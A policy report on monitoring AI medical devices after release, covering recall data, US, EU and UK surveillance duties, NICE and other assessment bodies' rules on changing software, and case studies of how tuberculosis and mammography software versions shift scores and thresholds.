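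Recalls are a weak measure of drift, partly because of how manufacturers classify the causes. Chen and colleagues examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that manufacturers attributed 68 (42%) to software design and only seven to software changes, and were still investigating 37. The data on all 510(k) recalls list 42 causes, none of which is a loss of accuracy over time. The closest is "software in the use environment", which no manufacturer gave for an AI device. Some cases of drift may be classified as software design problems, because the recorded cause comes mainly from the manufacturer's own investigation.

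Many recalls concern the equipment as much as the model. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had a recall. Manufacturers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined AI with hardware (12.1%), compared with 14 of the 664 that were standalone software (2.1%).

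Half of the 43 recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. A recall that early more likely reflects a fault present from the start than a gradual decline, though many of the devices are too new for one to have shown up. Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers issue in Europe, and found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. A payer who watched both sources would probably have had no warning of about half of the recalls, although some reports may exist under names that the search missed.

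A manufacturer can also restore lost accuracy through an ordinary update without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues did not count such updates, but there are probably many. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a new software version, whereas the recall studies found that only 5% to 6% of AI devices had been recalled.

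### What manufacturers must do

US manufacturers must report incidents, but no general rule requires them to measure how accurate their AI devices are in use. Under Section 522 of the main law on medical devices, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency has said this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to do much more surveillance of this kind. Cybersecurity offers an example of a firmer rule. Under a requirement that Congress passed in 2022, companies that want to sell devices that can connect to the internet must give the FDA a plan to monitor and fix security weaknesses after release (Congressional Research Service).

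Article 83 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires every manufacturer to run a post-market surveillance system that tracks a device's performance and safety throughout its life. The technical file must include a surveillance plan that sets out the methods, the data sources and the findings that would trigger action. Most manufacturers also write periodic safety reports, and notified bodies carry out unannounced audits. Article 88 comes closest to covering a slow decline in performance. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the rise could alter the balance of benefit and risk. But someone has to recognise each error as an incident, and the manufacturer chooses the method for detecting a rise.

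The EU rules leave manufacturers a lot of discretion. They require clinical follow-up after release, in proportion to the device's purpose and risks, but *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* found little systematic assessment of how radiology AI performs in continued use. Manufacturers may also lack the data. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes how a company that sells software for diabetic eye disease could regularly compare images from clinics with those in its original validation study, but the company would need technical access to the images and would have to satisfy data protection rules.

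Great Britain introduced similar duties in June 2025, including a surveillance plan and a 15-day limit for reporting serious incidents. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the manufacturer monitor performance in use? | Not in general, though the FDA can order a study | Yes, under a surveillance plan | Yes, under a surveillance plan |
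| What must it report? | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | Serious incidents, corrective actions and significant rises in lesser incidents | Much the same as in the EU |
| What can the public see? | Individual reports and recalls | Safety notices about corrective actions | Safety notices about corrective actions |

A payer in Europe therefore benefits from a stronger duty to monitor but may see less of the result, because the periodic reports usually go to the notified body or the regulator rather than the public. Safety notices, however, are public. Ren and colleagues searched the websites of 18 national regulators, including the UK's, and found 179 different notices about 39 of the 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 15 of the 41 devices that appeared in the notices database, compared with 28 of the other 862. The link between notices and recalls is partly circular,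 since both can describe the same correction, and the analysis does not show which came first.

### The FDA's request for comment

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, says the agency wanted strategies for detecting, assessing and mitigating changes in performance over time. Comments were due that December. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* argues that the FDA should update adverse event reporting to account for bias, false output from generative models, and drift.

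A year later, the request had not led to any requirement to monitor performance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which it published as a draft in January 2025, before the request. The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. Both documents may cover monitoring, but FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers.

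Congress's 2026 funding law gave the FDA 90 days to report which legal changes it would need to oversee how AI devices perform after release. In mid-2026, the website Legis1 still described the report as forthcoming.

Staffing is also a problem. The FDA unit that advised its reviewers on AI had about 40 people in early 2025, and about 15 of them were later laid off or chose to leave, current and former staff told Reuters. The unit's work included checking whether AI models' performance deteriorated over time. The health department says it continues to recruit.

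### Tools that no device regulator watches

Some AI tools used in hospitals are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative support, general wellness, keeping electronic patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes software that helps clinicians make decisions if the software meets several conditions. One is that the professional who receives its recommendations can independently review the basis for them.

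A program that books appointments or drafts visit notes may fall outside the definition of a medical device. So may one that suggests a drug and shows the guideline behind the suggestion. Companies cannot always easily tell whether their product meets the definition. The FDA recently revised its guidance on wellness products and decision support, a change the Congressional Research Service calls "somewhat deregulatory."

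The makers of these tools don't have to send the FDA adverse event reports, and the agency doesn't oversee recalls of them. If an update to a note-writing tool made it leave out drug allergies more often, a hospital might complain to the vendor, but other hospitals couldn't look up the complaint in a public database. Babic and colleagues note that a separate federal rule requires predictive tools in certified health record systems to come with a description of the model, much like a nutrition label. The description can show which patients the developer used to test the tool, but not whether the tool still works.

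Regulators in different countries monitor different AI products. At its February 2026 workshop, the MHRA included a language model that summarises patient notes among the AI devices it used as test cases, so British regulators may monitor a product that American regulators do not.

### How much more surveillance?

Coleman and Pencina want more surveillance, but only of devices that are both unpredictable and able to do medium or high levels of harm. They call a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for identical inputs, either immediately or after some time. They worry that broad requirements would delay useful products and raise costs, which would give rich hospitals a further advantage over poor ones. Coleman is a research fellow at the Paragon Health Institute, the US think tank that published their paper, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health.

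Coleman and Pencina propose two kinds of check. If the model's design does not itself cause variation but its outputs may shift as it takes in new data, the device would periodically repeat the manufacturer's original tests, at increasing intervals if it stays stable. If variation is built into the model, hospitals would collect errors, safety events and signs of decline from their health records. Hospitals with the same product would pool summary results in a registry to reveal outliers, and the registry would alert the FDA and the manufacturer to problems. Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputation.

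Monitoring only the products that Coleman and Pencina's definition treats as unpredictable would be cheaper than monitoring everything, but it would leave out locked models that become less accurate when their surroundings change. A locked model that reads scans counts as predictable because it always gives the same output for the same scan, even if it starts to miss nodules when the hospital buys new scanners. Repeating the original tests wouldn't detect this drift, because the model would get the same score on the old scans. Coleman and Pencina also allow for extra tests on data from hospitals, which could detect it. A payer that adopted their approach would do better to select products for monitoring by how much harm a wrong answer could do and how much the products' surroundings change.

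Some opponents of new FDA powers argue that the existing rules are flexible enough. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agency can already exempt types of moderate-risk device from 510(k) review and had been considering this for several kinds of radiology AI. An exemption would remove that review before sale and some of the public record it creates, so any later surveillance would matter more.

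AEGIS, the checking procedure that Afdideh and colleagues demonstrated on a sepsis model, would run continuously and cover locked as well as retrained models. Each time new patient data arrive, it retrains the model and sorts the new version into one of four categories: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. It can separately raise an alarm about the version already in use. In one test on deliberately distorted data, it approved the new version while warning that the current one was at risk.

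Checks on retrained models can be strict. One retrained sepsis model had a sensitivity of 70.2%, down from 72.3% for the original. That was above the team's fixed minimum of 66%, but the team allowed a drop of only 1.5 points, so the new version went to clinical review. It would have passed under a ten-point margin like the one for Fibresolve.

The team also tested whether AEGIS could detect real differences between two hospitals, using 100 batches of patients from each at several batch sizes. It raised no false alarms on patients from the original hospital, and it detected the other hospital's patients every time once a batch had 500 or more. An intensive care unit that admits 1,000 patients a year would need six months to collect 500.

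AEGIS detects such differences with a drift score, which measures only whether the incoming data have changed. The score would miss a change in the disease itself or in how doctors diagnose it, and it could rise after a harmless shift. Afdideh and colleagues have not tested the system in routine care. It is designed as an internal tool for manufacturers, so payers would see the alarms only if a regulator or a contract required the company to share them.

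Babic and colleagues suggest a lighter duty, under which manufacturers would report to the FDA every three months if they had significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use had substantially changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar results. If the FDA published the reports, payers would have a dated list of changes, though the list would still depend on manufacturers knowing what had changed at each hospital.

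Lee and colleagues raise the possibility of clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. The manufacturer would then have to produce evidence even if nobody had reported a problem, and insurers could review their own decisions on the same date.

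## What assessment bodies ask of AI that changes

Regulators monitor a device to check that it is still safe and still performs as claimed. Payers also need to know whether the studies behind their coverage decisions still apply to the product hospitals are using. Health technology assessment (HTA) bodies assess this, and several have published their expectations. Most of these are advisory, so companies and buyers may ignore them, and the most detailed are only proposals.

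### NICE's evidence standards framework

England's main document is NICE's evidence standards framework, first published in December 2018. In a March 2019 user guide, NICE warned that the framework was not designed for adaptive algorithms. NICE began a wider update in June 2021 and added adaptive algorithms on 9 August 2022, after consulting experts at Imperial College London, the University of Birmingham and the Alan Turing Institute, according to Medtech Insight's *UK's NICE Outlines Standards That AI and Data-Driven Medtech Should Meet*. HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022) reports that NICE also identified a subset of standards for products still in evidence-generation programmes.

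The framework has 21 standards and sorts digital health technologies into three tiers. Tier C covers products that diagnose or treat a condition or guide its care, and only these need evidence of effectiveness. The standard that deals with change, standard 16, applies to all three tiers. Under it, the company and whoever evaluates the product should draw up a plan for tracking how much people use it and how well it keeps working. For AI, and for any product that the company expects to update, NICE also wants them to agree on "post-deployment reporting of changes in performance". The agreement may cover:

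- the company's plans for updates, including how often the algorithm will "retrain, re-version or change functionality";
- where the retraining data will come from, and how the company will check their quality;
- how the company will measure performance over time, so as to catch the effects of its own updates and of changes in the surroundings;
- how it will detect a decline that affects only some groups of people;
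- whether anyone independent reviews the changes;
- how and when the company will report changes, and to whom.

If the intended purpose changes, or if new functions change both the purpose and the product's classification, NICE wants a new evaluation.

The mammography vendor from the first section, whose new version found more small cancers but flagged more harmless calcium deposits, would have to report the change to a buyer who had agreed such a plan. The buyer would then have to decide for itself how to respond. Standard 16 doesn't require a new evaluation, because it sets no limit on how far performance may move and the software's purpose hasn't changed.

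Standard 16 originated with adaptive algorithms, but it also covers locked products that get new versions. A company that follows it would also look for the effects of a new scanner or a different mix of patients. The standard applies to software that no device regulator oversees, too, because tier A includes tools for administrative staff.

Other standards help a buyer assess a new version. Under standard 5, a company should be able to name the datasets it used for training and testing, including their versions. Standard 14 calls for studies of the product itself, and a company that relies on studies of a similar product must explain why they apply. The standard doesn't specify whether an earlier version counts as the same product or a similar one. Standard 15 suggests running AI "in silent mode" before a site adopts it, which means the software processes local patients' data but nobody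 uses the results in care. A hospital could do the same before each major update, though NICE describes the method only for first adoption.

NICE states that the framework "is not mandated", so NHS commissioners can buy software without using it. NICE expects to revise the framework once the MHRA has reformed the rules on software and AI. NICE's statement of intent on AI lists the evaluation of adaptive algorithms among the subjects on which it may add standards.

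### How NICE treats change in its own guidance

NICE also assesses some products itself. The manual for its HealthTech programme describes three routes (NICE, 2025). The early-use route is for products that have regulatory approval but need more evidence, the routine-use route is for those that may suit the whole NHS, and the existing-use route is for those already established there. A committee can recommend an early-use product on condition that the company collects more evidence. The recommendation lasts for a fixed period, after which NICE reassesses the product for routine use.

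An evidence generation plan lists the company's duties in the meantime. In the plan for a radiotherapy data system, NICE requires companies to confirm within six months that they have agreements to collect the data, and to report every year on whether collection is on course. Companies should also tell NICE as soon as possible if the technology changes significantly in a way that affects the evidence. NICE reserves the right to withdraw its guidance if data collection is late. A draft plan for AI software that NICE put out for consultation contains a similar duty to report significant changes.

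The duty protects the study, because if a vendor replaced its model halfway through the evidence period, NICE would receive combined results from two different products. But the company decides which changes are significant, and under the plan a loss of accuracy matters only if it compromises the evidence.

Outside such plans, NICE mostly waits for new evidence. It says it will review its guidance on AI that analyses chest X-rays if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations. Releasing a new version does not produce that evidence, so someone has to study the version first. NICE has removed one product, Red dot, from this guidance because it is no longer available in the UK, which is an easy change for an assessor to notice.

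NICE has also developed the National HealthTech Access Programme with the health department, NHS England and the MHRA, which carries a funding mandate like the one for medicines. One of its first two topics, announced in February 2026, is AI that helps pathologists diagnose breast and prostate cancer. The mandate makes missing a change in a product more costly, because the NHS would have to keep funding a recommended product whose accuracy had slipped until NICE revisited the decision.

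### Why evidence goes out of date

NICE commissioned advice on harder cases from its Decision Support Unit, a research group based at the University of Sheffield. When the unit described the project in *Review of evaluation challenges for novel AI technologies ('Frontier AI')*, it used "frontier AI" in the ordinary sense of the most capable general-purpose models. The finished report, *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), defines the term differently. An AI product of any size or novelty counts as frontier AI if it can change in meaningful ways after deployment and nobody can separate its effects on care, costs and risk from the way people configure, connect and govern it.

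Their main example is an assistant inside the electronic patient record that drafts clinical notes. One hospital may require a clinician to edit and sign every draft, while another may let the assistant fill in record fields and start follow-up actions unless someone overrides it. These uses share a product name but differ in their risks, their workload and the evidence a payer would want. By contrast, a locked tool that flags possible collapsed lungs on X-rays, with stable versions and infrequent updates, would not usually count as frontier AI.

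Hill and colleagues expect evidence on locked tools of this kind to stay valid longer under ordinary HTA assumptions. That comparison is reasonable, but locked tools drift too. Since the FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device, a payer that closely scrutinised only frontier AI would probably miss most of the authorised devices it now pays for.

The report's central idea is evidence decay, meaning that sound evidence loses relevance because the product in use is no longer the one researchers studied. Some decay affects every technology. Drug trial results become less useful as rival treatments appear, doctors treat different patients, and new drugs take over earlier or later stages of treatment. The drug itself stays the same, whereas a frontier AI product changes along with its surroundings.

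Hill and colleagues largely accept the objection that HTA bodies already cope with uncertain and variable technologies. They think that NICE, through its work on screening, diagnostics and reorganised services, already knows most of the problems people raise about AI. For example, accuracy may not lead to better health, results from specialist centres may not carry over to ordinary hospitals, and usual care may vary too much to be a good comparator.

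They argue that frontier AI differs in two respects. First, change after deployment is part of how these products work, and it can be rapid. Second, the changes are spread across many parts of the system, often in small steps that nobody labels as a new version. A vendor or hospital can alter the underlying model, the documents it draws on, the instructions that shape its answers, the safety controls, or the way the tool fits into clinical work. An assessor who tracked only the model's version number would miss changes to the other four.

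The second point is stronger because it explains why reviews on a fixed schedule don't solve the problem. A review every three years would be too late for some products and unnecessary for others, so Hill and colleagues want NICE to link reviews to the risk that a product has changed. Their argument relies more on how these systems work than on measurements of declining performance. They reviewed 37 documents (17 guidance or policy papers, 18 peer-reviewed studies or reviews, and two preprints) and found few formal evaluations of frontier AI.

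Deciding which changes should trigger reassessment is harder. If an HTA body sets a strict threshold, companies have a reason to make changes without reporting them, while a loose one lets changes that alter a product's value go unreviewed. Participants in the MHRA's workshop had the same difficulty deciding which changes were significant, but an HTA body may need a different threshold. For example, an update that doubles the time clinicians spend checking results could make a product poor value without making it less safe.

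### Twelve recommendations in three tiers

Hill and colleagues make twelve recommendations and group them by how easily NICE could carry them out. The grouping is their own judgement.

| Feasibility | Recommendation | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| High, near term | 4. Strengthen transparency | Companies state the assessed use, known limits and weaker results in subgroups |
| | 6. Treat people and AI together as the intervention | Evidence covers training, oversight and over-reliance |
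| | 9. Justify the comparator at the start | NICE compares the tool with real NHS practice |
| | 11. Strengthen economic evidence | Models cover the product's whole life |
| Moderate, after piloting | 2. Tie guidance to a version, configuration and scope | NICE names in advance the changes that prompt a review |
| | 5. Add a frontier AI checklist | Every assessment reports the same minimum information |
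| | 8. Analyse whether results transfer to the NHS | Companies plan how to collect UK real-world evidence |
| | 12. Use conditional recommendations | Access depends on monitoring, with criteria for stopping |
| Lower, longer term | 1. Specify the system exactly | Companies describe every component and how it is set up |
| | 3. Require a change plan | Companies set out expected updates and how they will test and report them |
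| | 7. Build NICE's own expertise | Committees get standing technical and clinical support |
| | 10. Count the work of implementation | Assessments include buying, connecting and securing the system |

The system description in recommendation 1 would be an inventory of the system-in-use, covering the model, the software that coordinates it, the sources it searches, its prompt templates, its safety filters, the points where people check its output, its intended users and its links to other systems. A later assessor could compare this inventory with what a hospital is running to see what has changed.

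Recommendation 3 borrows from the FDA's predetermined change control plans but has a different purpose. The committee would read the plan to learn which large changes to expect, and decide at the outset which of them should reopen the guidance. NICE would not approve the plan or rule on safety. For a documentation tool that its vendor updates every month, the plan would state how the vendor tests each update, when it notifies NICE or the commissioners, and how many small changes would together justify a review. The company and the assessor would then at least have to settle a question that the MHRA's participants left open.

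Few companies have written such a plan for a regulator. If a company has none, Hill and colleagues would accept an equivalent that it writes only for HTA.

Recommendation 2 depends on recommendation 1, which is in the lowest feasibility tier. NICE can't tie guidance to a configuration that nobody has described. Hill and colleagues call the description foundational but say the information is not yet consistently available. Reviews by the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research in England, found that the model was not even specified for many generative AI products with claimed clinical uses. In the meantime, NICE could record a model name, a version number and a short list of settings, which would reveal some changes but not an edited prompt.

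NICE does not appear to have adopted any of the twelve suggestions in the Sheffield report, and Hill and colleagues note there that it "is not bound to do so". In its 2026/27 delivery plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE commits to keeping its evaluation processes suitable for AI, "including adaptive systems", and to helping shape how assessors evaluate AI products that change. The plan does not mention the Sheffield report or set a deadline for a rule on versions. NICE's early-use route already offers conditional recommendations, as the report suggests, but it did so before the report appeared.

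### France, Finland, Canada and the EU

France's Haute Autorité de Santé (HAS), which assesses devices for reimbursement, published guidance in 2020 for companies whose devices contain AI. For products that learn continuously, HAS asks the company to explain why the learning data are representative and to specify how often the algorithm updates. These requests are narrower than NICE's standard 16, but the company has more reason to answer them because it is asking the public insurer to pay.

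Finland's Digi-HTA framework, from 2019, covers digital health services that use AI but did not include specific guidance on continuous learning, so a Finnish assessor using it would have had to raise updates as a general question about the product. South Korea added an assessment guideline for innovative technologies in 2021, but the AI part covered only imaging.

Canada's Drug Agency, formerly CADTH, has mainly described the problem. According to Hill and colleagues, the agency warned in 2022 that a single round of evidence before sale is often insufficient for products that keep learning, and pointed to continuing monitoring and predefined limits on acceptable performance. At the time, Health Canada had not authorised any device of this kind. The agency's 2025 watch list of emerging technologies reports that some clinicians already use general-purpose AI tools without their employer's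 approval. When an assessor compares a tool with "usual care", that care may therefore already include unmonitored use of similar tools.

Since January 2025, Regulation 2021/2282 has required EU member states to jointly assess the clinical evidence for new cancer medicines and advanced therapies. *Beyond CE Marking* (Ntais and Talias, 2026) reports that selected high-risk devices are due to be included from 2026, and that the European Commission published detailed rules for assessing devices in October 2025. Most AI software will probably not be among the selected devices. For products that are included, each country still has to judge costs, local practice and whether its hospitals can run the technology.

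A separate European project, ASSESS-DHT, is trying to standardise how HTA bodies assess digital products. Its *D4.5 Manual for piloting assessment methods for digital health technologies* (2025) is an advisory, interim version for assessors and developers to try out. NICE is among the contributors, so lessons from the pilots could also inform practice in England.

### Assessment across a product's life

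In life-cycle HTA, assessors return to a technology as evidence accumulates and the technology changes. Ntais and Talias, health management researchers in Cyprus, divide the process into six phases: looking ahead for new products and talking to their makers early, appraisal before adoption, an explicit decision, controlled introduction, monitoring in real use, and reassessment. Reassessment happens on a fixed date or after a trigger, and ends in a decision to continue, expand, restrict or stop.

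Suppose a health service is considering software that warns of sepsis. Before the service buys it, the assessor records the version, the alarm threshold and the wards where staff will use it. The service then introduces the software in a few hospitals and collects data on alarms, treatment and deaths. If the vendor retrains the model in the second year, the assessor compares results from before and after the change, and the service can restrict the software to the wards where it still works.

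Ntais and Talias want each assessment of an AI system to apply to a specific version, along with its training data, data sources, thresholds, interface and workflow. Under their approach, any change that could affect clinical performance, in all patients or in a subgroup, could trigger a reassessment, even if the intended use stays the same. NICE's standard 16 calls for a new evaluation only when the purpose changes. Ntais and Talias's rule would reopen the decision on the updated mammography software, but NICE's would not.

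They drew their proposed model from 56 sources in a narrative review and did not test it. Past practice suggests where it could fail. NICE's guidance on medicines and other technologies used to state that reviews would follow after a set period, but Hill and colleagues write that NICE relatively rarely carried them out, because other work competed for the same staff. Registry data did not always help, because nobody could tell whether they contained important new information without considerable analysis.

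AI systems can also change faster than NICE can assess them. According to NICE's manual, scoping typically takes about 10 weeks and assessment another 12 to 30, so a committee would normally first meet at least 22 weeks after work began, though early-use assessments can be quicker. A vendor that releases a version every three months would have issued another before the committee met. NICE also expects most of its assessments to cover several products, each with its own release schedule. Its guidance on fracture detection, for example, covered five AI tools. NICE could not reassess every release, so it would need a quick way to tell which ones need reassessment.

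Such a filter needs data that most health systems don't collect. Electronic records, insurance claims and registries do not consistently record which device, or which version of its software, a clinician used. If a record shows that software flagged a scan in March but not which version it was, no later analysis can separate the old version's results from the new one's. Ntais and Talias recommend a minimum set of arrangements, including fields for the device and version, a core dataset that everyone agrees on before adoption, links to patients' outcomes and use of services, and an analysis plan written in advance. They want the coverage agreement or the implementation budget to pay for this. Even then, patients who receive the new version may differ from those who received the old one in ways the data don't capture.

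The most detailed demands compare as follows.

| Document | Status | Version specified? | Change plan? | Real-world data? | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE's evidence standards framework | Advisory | For training and test data | Yes, agreed with the evaluator | Yes, from UK pilots and continued reporting | When the intended purpose changes |
| NICE's early-use guidance | Condition of a recommendation | Company reports significant changes | A duty to report, within the evidence plan | Where the evidence plan calls for it | At the end of a fixed period |
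| Hill and colleagues | Proposed to NICE | Yes, with configuration and scope | Yes | Yes, under a UK plan | After listed changes or warning signs in use |
| Ntais and Talias | Academic proposal | Yes, with data, thresholds and workflow | Monitoring of versions | Yes, linked to outcomes | On a fixed date, or after a change that could affect performance |

### Too little evidence to begin with

Reassessment assumes a first assessment with solid evidence, which many products lack. At the November 2026 European conference of ISPOR, a society for health economists and outcomes researchers, NICE staff presented a review of the agency's guidance from 2010 to 2026. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, covers 236 digital products in 33 evaluations, six of them unfinished. NICE used the early-use route for 28 of the 33. In 15 of the 27 published evaluations,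 it classed evidence of effectiveness as an essential gap because studies lacked a comparison with standard care or were too short.

The figures describe the products NICE chose to examine, not the market as a whole. They include apps and websites without AI, and NICE uses the early-use route specifically for immature products. But *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 conference abstract on NICE's work, reaches a similar conclusion about AI in particular, that the technologies "appear positive but lack evidence". Even so, NICE recommended early or routine access to at least some of the products in 23 of the 27 published evaluations. For many products, an assessor would therefore be comparing a new version with a baseline that is itself provisional.

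Assessors also disagree about the same products. *Advancing the Assessment of Digital Health Innovation* (Barcina, van Haasteren and colleagues), another study at the 2026 conference, examined AI systems that support screening and diagnosis and had been assessed by at least two HTA agencies between 2020 and 2025. It found more than 15 such systems across six jurisdictions. The agencies reached different conclusions from similar data and did not explain how to produce the additional evidence they requested. A positive assessment did not clearly lead hospitals to adopt the product.

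All the researchers work for the trade association MedTech Europe or for device manufacturers, which would benefit from more predictable and perhaps more lenient assessments. They suggest that agencies rely too much on clinical benefit when judging tools meant to save time, but a payer may reasonably want proof that the saved time is worth something. The disagreement between agencies is harder to dismiss, though its cause is unclear. Barcina and colleagues attribute it to differences in interpretation and to criteria that changed over the period. Some agencies may also have assessed different releases of the same product, up to five years apart, but the published abstract gives no version numbers.

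## Testing a new version against the old one

An assessor without time to repeat a full assessment for every release can still check whether a release changes the results, usually with a paired test. The tester collects past cases with known answers, keeps them from the developers, and runs both versions on all of them. Because the cases are the same, any difference in the results comes from the software.

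### Counting the disagreements

Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, do not help the tester choose between them. Suppose that, out of n cases, only the new version is right about b and only the old version is right about c. The new version's share of correct answers is then higher by (b − c)/n. If the two versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, so b and c would be roughly equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the versions were equally accurate.

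The split between the two versions of Fibresolve was eight to two in favour of the new one. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine, so this is weak evidence that the new version is better.

The tester should count errors among people with the condition separately from errors among people without it. Otherwise a version that missed 20 more cancers but raised 50 fewer false alarms would look like an improvement of 30 cases.

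A hospital can also test a new version on its own patients with little expert review. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes having both versions read new cases without known answers, with experts working out the answer only where the versions differ. For Fibresolve, experts would have reviewed ten patients out of 300. The hospital learns which version is right more often, but not how many patients both versions miss.

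### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

In tuberculosis screening, software scores each chest X-ray, and people whose score is above the threshold give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The World Health Organization conditionally recommends such software as an alternative to human readers.

In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 of the software, which is made by the South Korean company Lunit. They ran both versions on X-rays from 2,708 people screened at mobile events in Ho Chi Minh City, Viet Nam, between 2019 and 2021. Of these people, 280 tested positive for tuberculosis on a molecular sputum test.

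The area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.78, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.029). But the new version also gave higher scores to people with and without tuberculosis. The median rose from 0.35 to 0.61 overall, and from 0.29 to 0.57 among people without the disease. Suppose a programme had set its threshold at 0.217, which caught 90% of cases with the old version, and then installed the update without changing the threshold.

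| | Old version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.217 | New version, threshold 0.480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 253 | 270 | 253 |
| People with tuberculosis missed | 27 | 10 | 27 |
| People without tuberculosis flagged | 1,315 | 1,868 | 1,380 |
| Sensitivity | 90.4% | 96.4% | 90.4% |
| Specificity | 45.8% | 23.1% | 43.2% |

At the old threshold, specificity fell by half. The programme would have sent 570 more people for a laboratory test, an increase of 36.4%, and found 17 more cases. A programme with spare laboratory capacity might accept that, but in one without it, the queue would grow for no obvious reason.

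Raising the threshold to 0.480 brought sensitivity back to 90.4% and specificity to 43.2%, which was not significantly different from the old version's 45.8%. The update therefore brought no gain at the sensitivity the programme wanted. The area under the curve had risen because the new version ranked people better at thresholds that catch between 25% and 75% of cases. Above 75%, where screening programmes usually operate, the two versions' curves mostly overlapped.

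Some patients may still benefit. Among people with previous tuberculosis, whose X-rays are harder for such software to read, the area under the curve rose from 0.67 to 0.73. Most of that gain came from men aged 55 and over. The gain was also mainly in the 25% to 75% range, so a programme would have to check whether it holds at the threshold the programme uses.

Most people in the study had a sputum test because a radiologist had seen signs of tuberculosis on their X-ray, so few of them had normal lungs. In ordinary screening, both versions would probably flag a smaller share of people. Codlin and colleagues warn that a programme cannot use their data to choose a threshold.

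An update can also move the threshold in the opposite direction. CAD4TB, made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging, scores X-rays from 0 to 100. In a community screening programme in South Africa, versions 5, 6 and 7 had similar areas under the curve (0.78, 0.79 and 0.80), but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20. A programme that updated from version 6 to version 7 but kept the threshold at 47 would have flagged too few people and missed cases. This mistake is harder to notice than the one with Lunit, because the laboratory would have less work.

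Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found a larger gain from version 7 in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*. They tested versions 6 and 7 on X-rays from 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, 288 of whom had tuberculosis. The area under the curve rose from 0.83 to 0.87. At 90% sensitivity, specificity rose from 55% to 65%. The threshold needed for that sensitivity fell from 52 to 21, so a programme would get the benefit only if it reset its threshold.

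The right threshold also depended on the X-ray equipment. Across five X-ray systems, version 7 needed thresholds from 7 to 39 to reach 90% sensitivity, while version 6 needed 51 to 54. Some of this variation is due to chance, since only 17 people imaged on one system had tuberculosis, and some is due to version 7 spreading its scores more widely. Even so, a single national threshold for the new version could work well in one clinic and badly in another.

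### Who resets the threshold

A threshold determines how many cases a programme misses and how many tests it pays for, so the choice belongs at least partly to the payer. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of tuberculosis software, call it a "clinical resource-allocation policy". In a Philippine project they cite, which used another product, qXR, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 increased the share of laboratory tests saved from 24.9% to 41.9% and the share of cases missed from 4.4% to 10.0%. These figures are estimates, because most people the software did not flag never had a laboratory test.

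Resetting a threshold takes work. One method, which a World Health Organization research programme recommends, is to screen people without the software at first and use their results to choose the threshold. Another is to adjust the threshold in steps while using the software. Codlin and colleagues point out that programmes may now have to repeat this for each version. In the first evaluation of a breast screening product called Mia on a particular make of mammography machine, researchers gave the vendor 16,204 screening examinations to set a threshold for the site. A hospital that does this needs separate cases to check the threshold, because a threshold usually looks better on the cases used to choose it.

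The programme also has to know that the model has changed. Some updates alter only the software's interface or speed, and a programme could adopt them quickly. According to Codlin and colleagues, programme staff have so far discovered changes that affect accuracy only by investigating. Vendors could spare them much of this work by stating which kind of update they are releasing and how the scores have shifted.

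Chen and colleagues want programmes to lock the version they use and treat each update as a change to a clinical intervention. The programme would first run the new version in silent mode, then reset the threshold, check that the laboratory can cope, and keep a way to return to the old version.

### Which cancers the new version finds

The NHS breast screening programme already has test sets of difficult mammograms from PERFORMS, a quality assurance scheme for human readers. *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the scheme. Pathologists have confirmed the diagnoses, so nobody has to wait years to learn whether an answer was right.

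Researchers ran two successive versions of Lunit's mammography software on ten PERFORMS sets, 600 cases in total, and compared them with more than 1,200 human readers who had taken the same tests between 2012 and 2023. The area under the curve was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one. Specificity was 87.4% for the old version and 88.2% for the new one, compared with an average of 79.0% for the human readers. Neither the area under the curve nor sensitivity differed significantly between the two versions.

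That result would reassure a buyer that the update had not made the product much worse. It does not prove that the versions are equally good, because a test on 600 cases can miss a small drop in performance. Showing that an update is no worse would require a non-inferiority margin set in advance. PERFORMS sets also contain a far higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening does. The researchers did not test how radiologists would behave when using the software.

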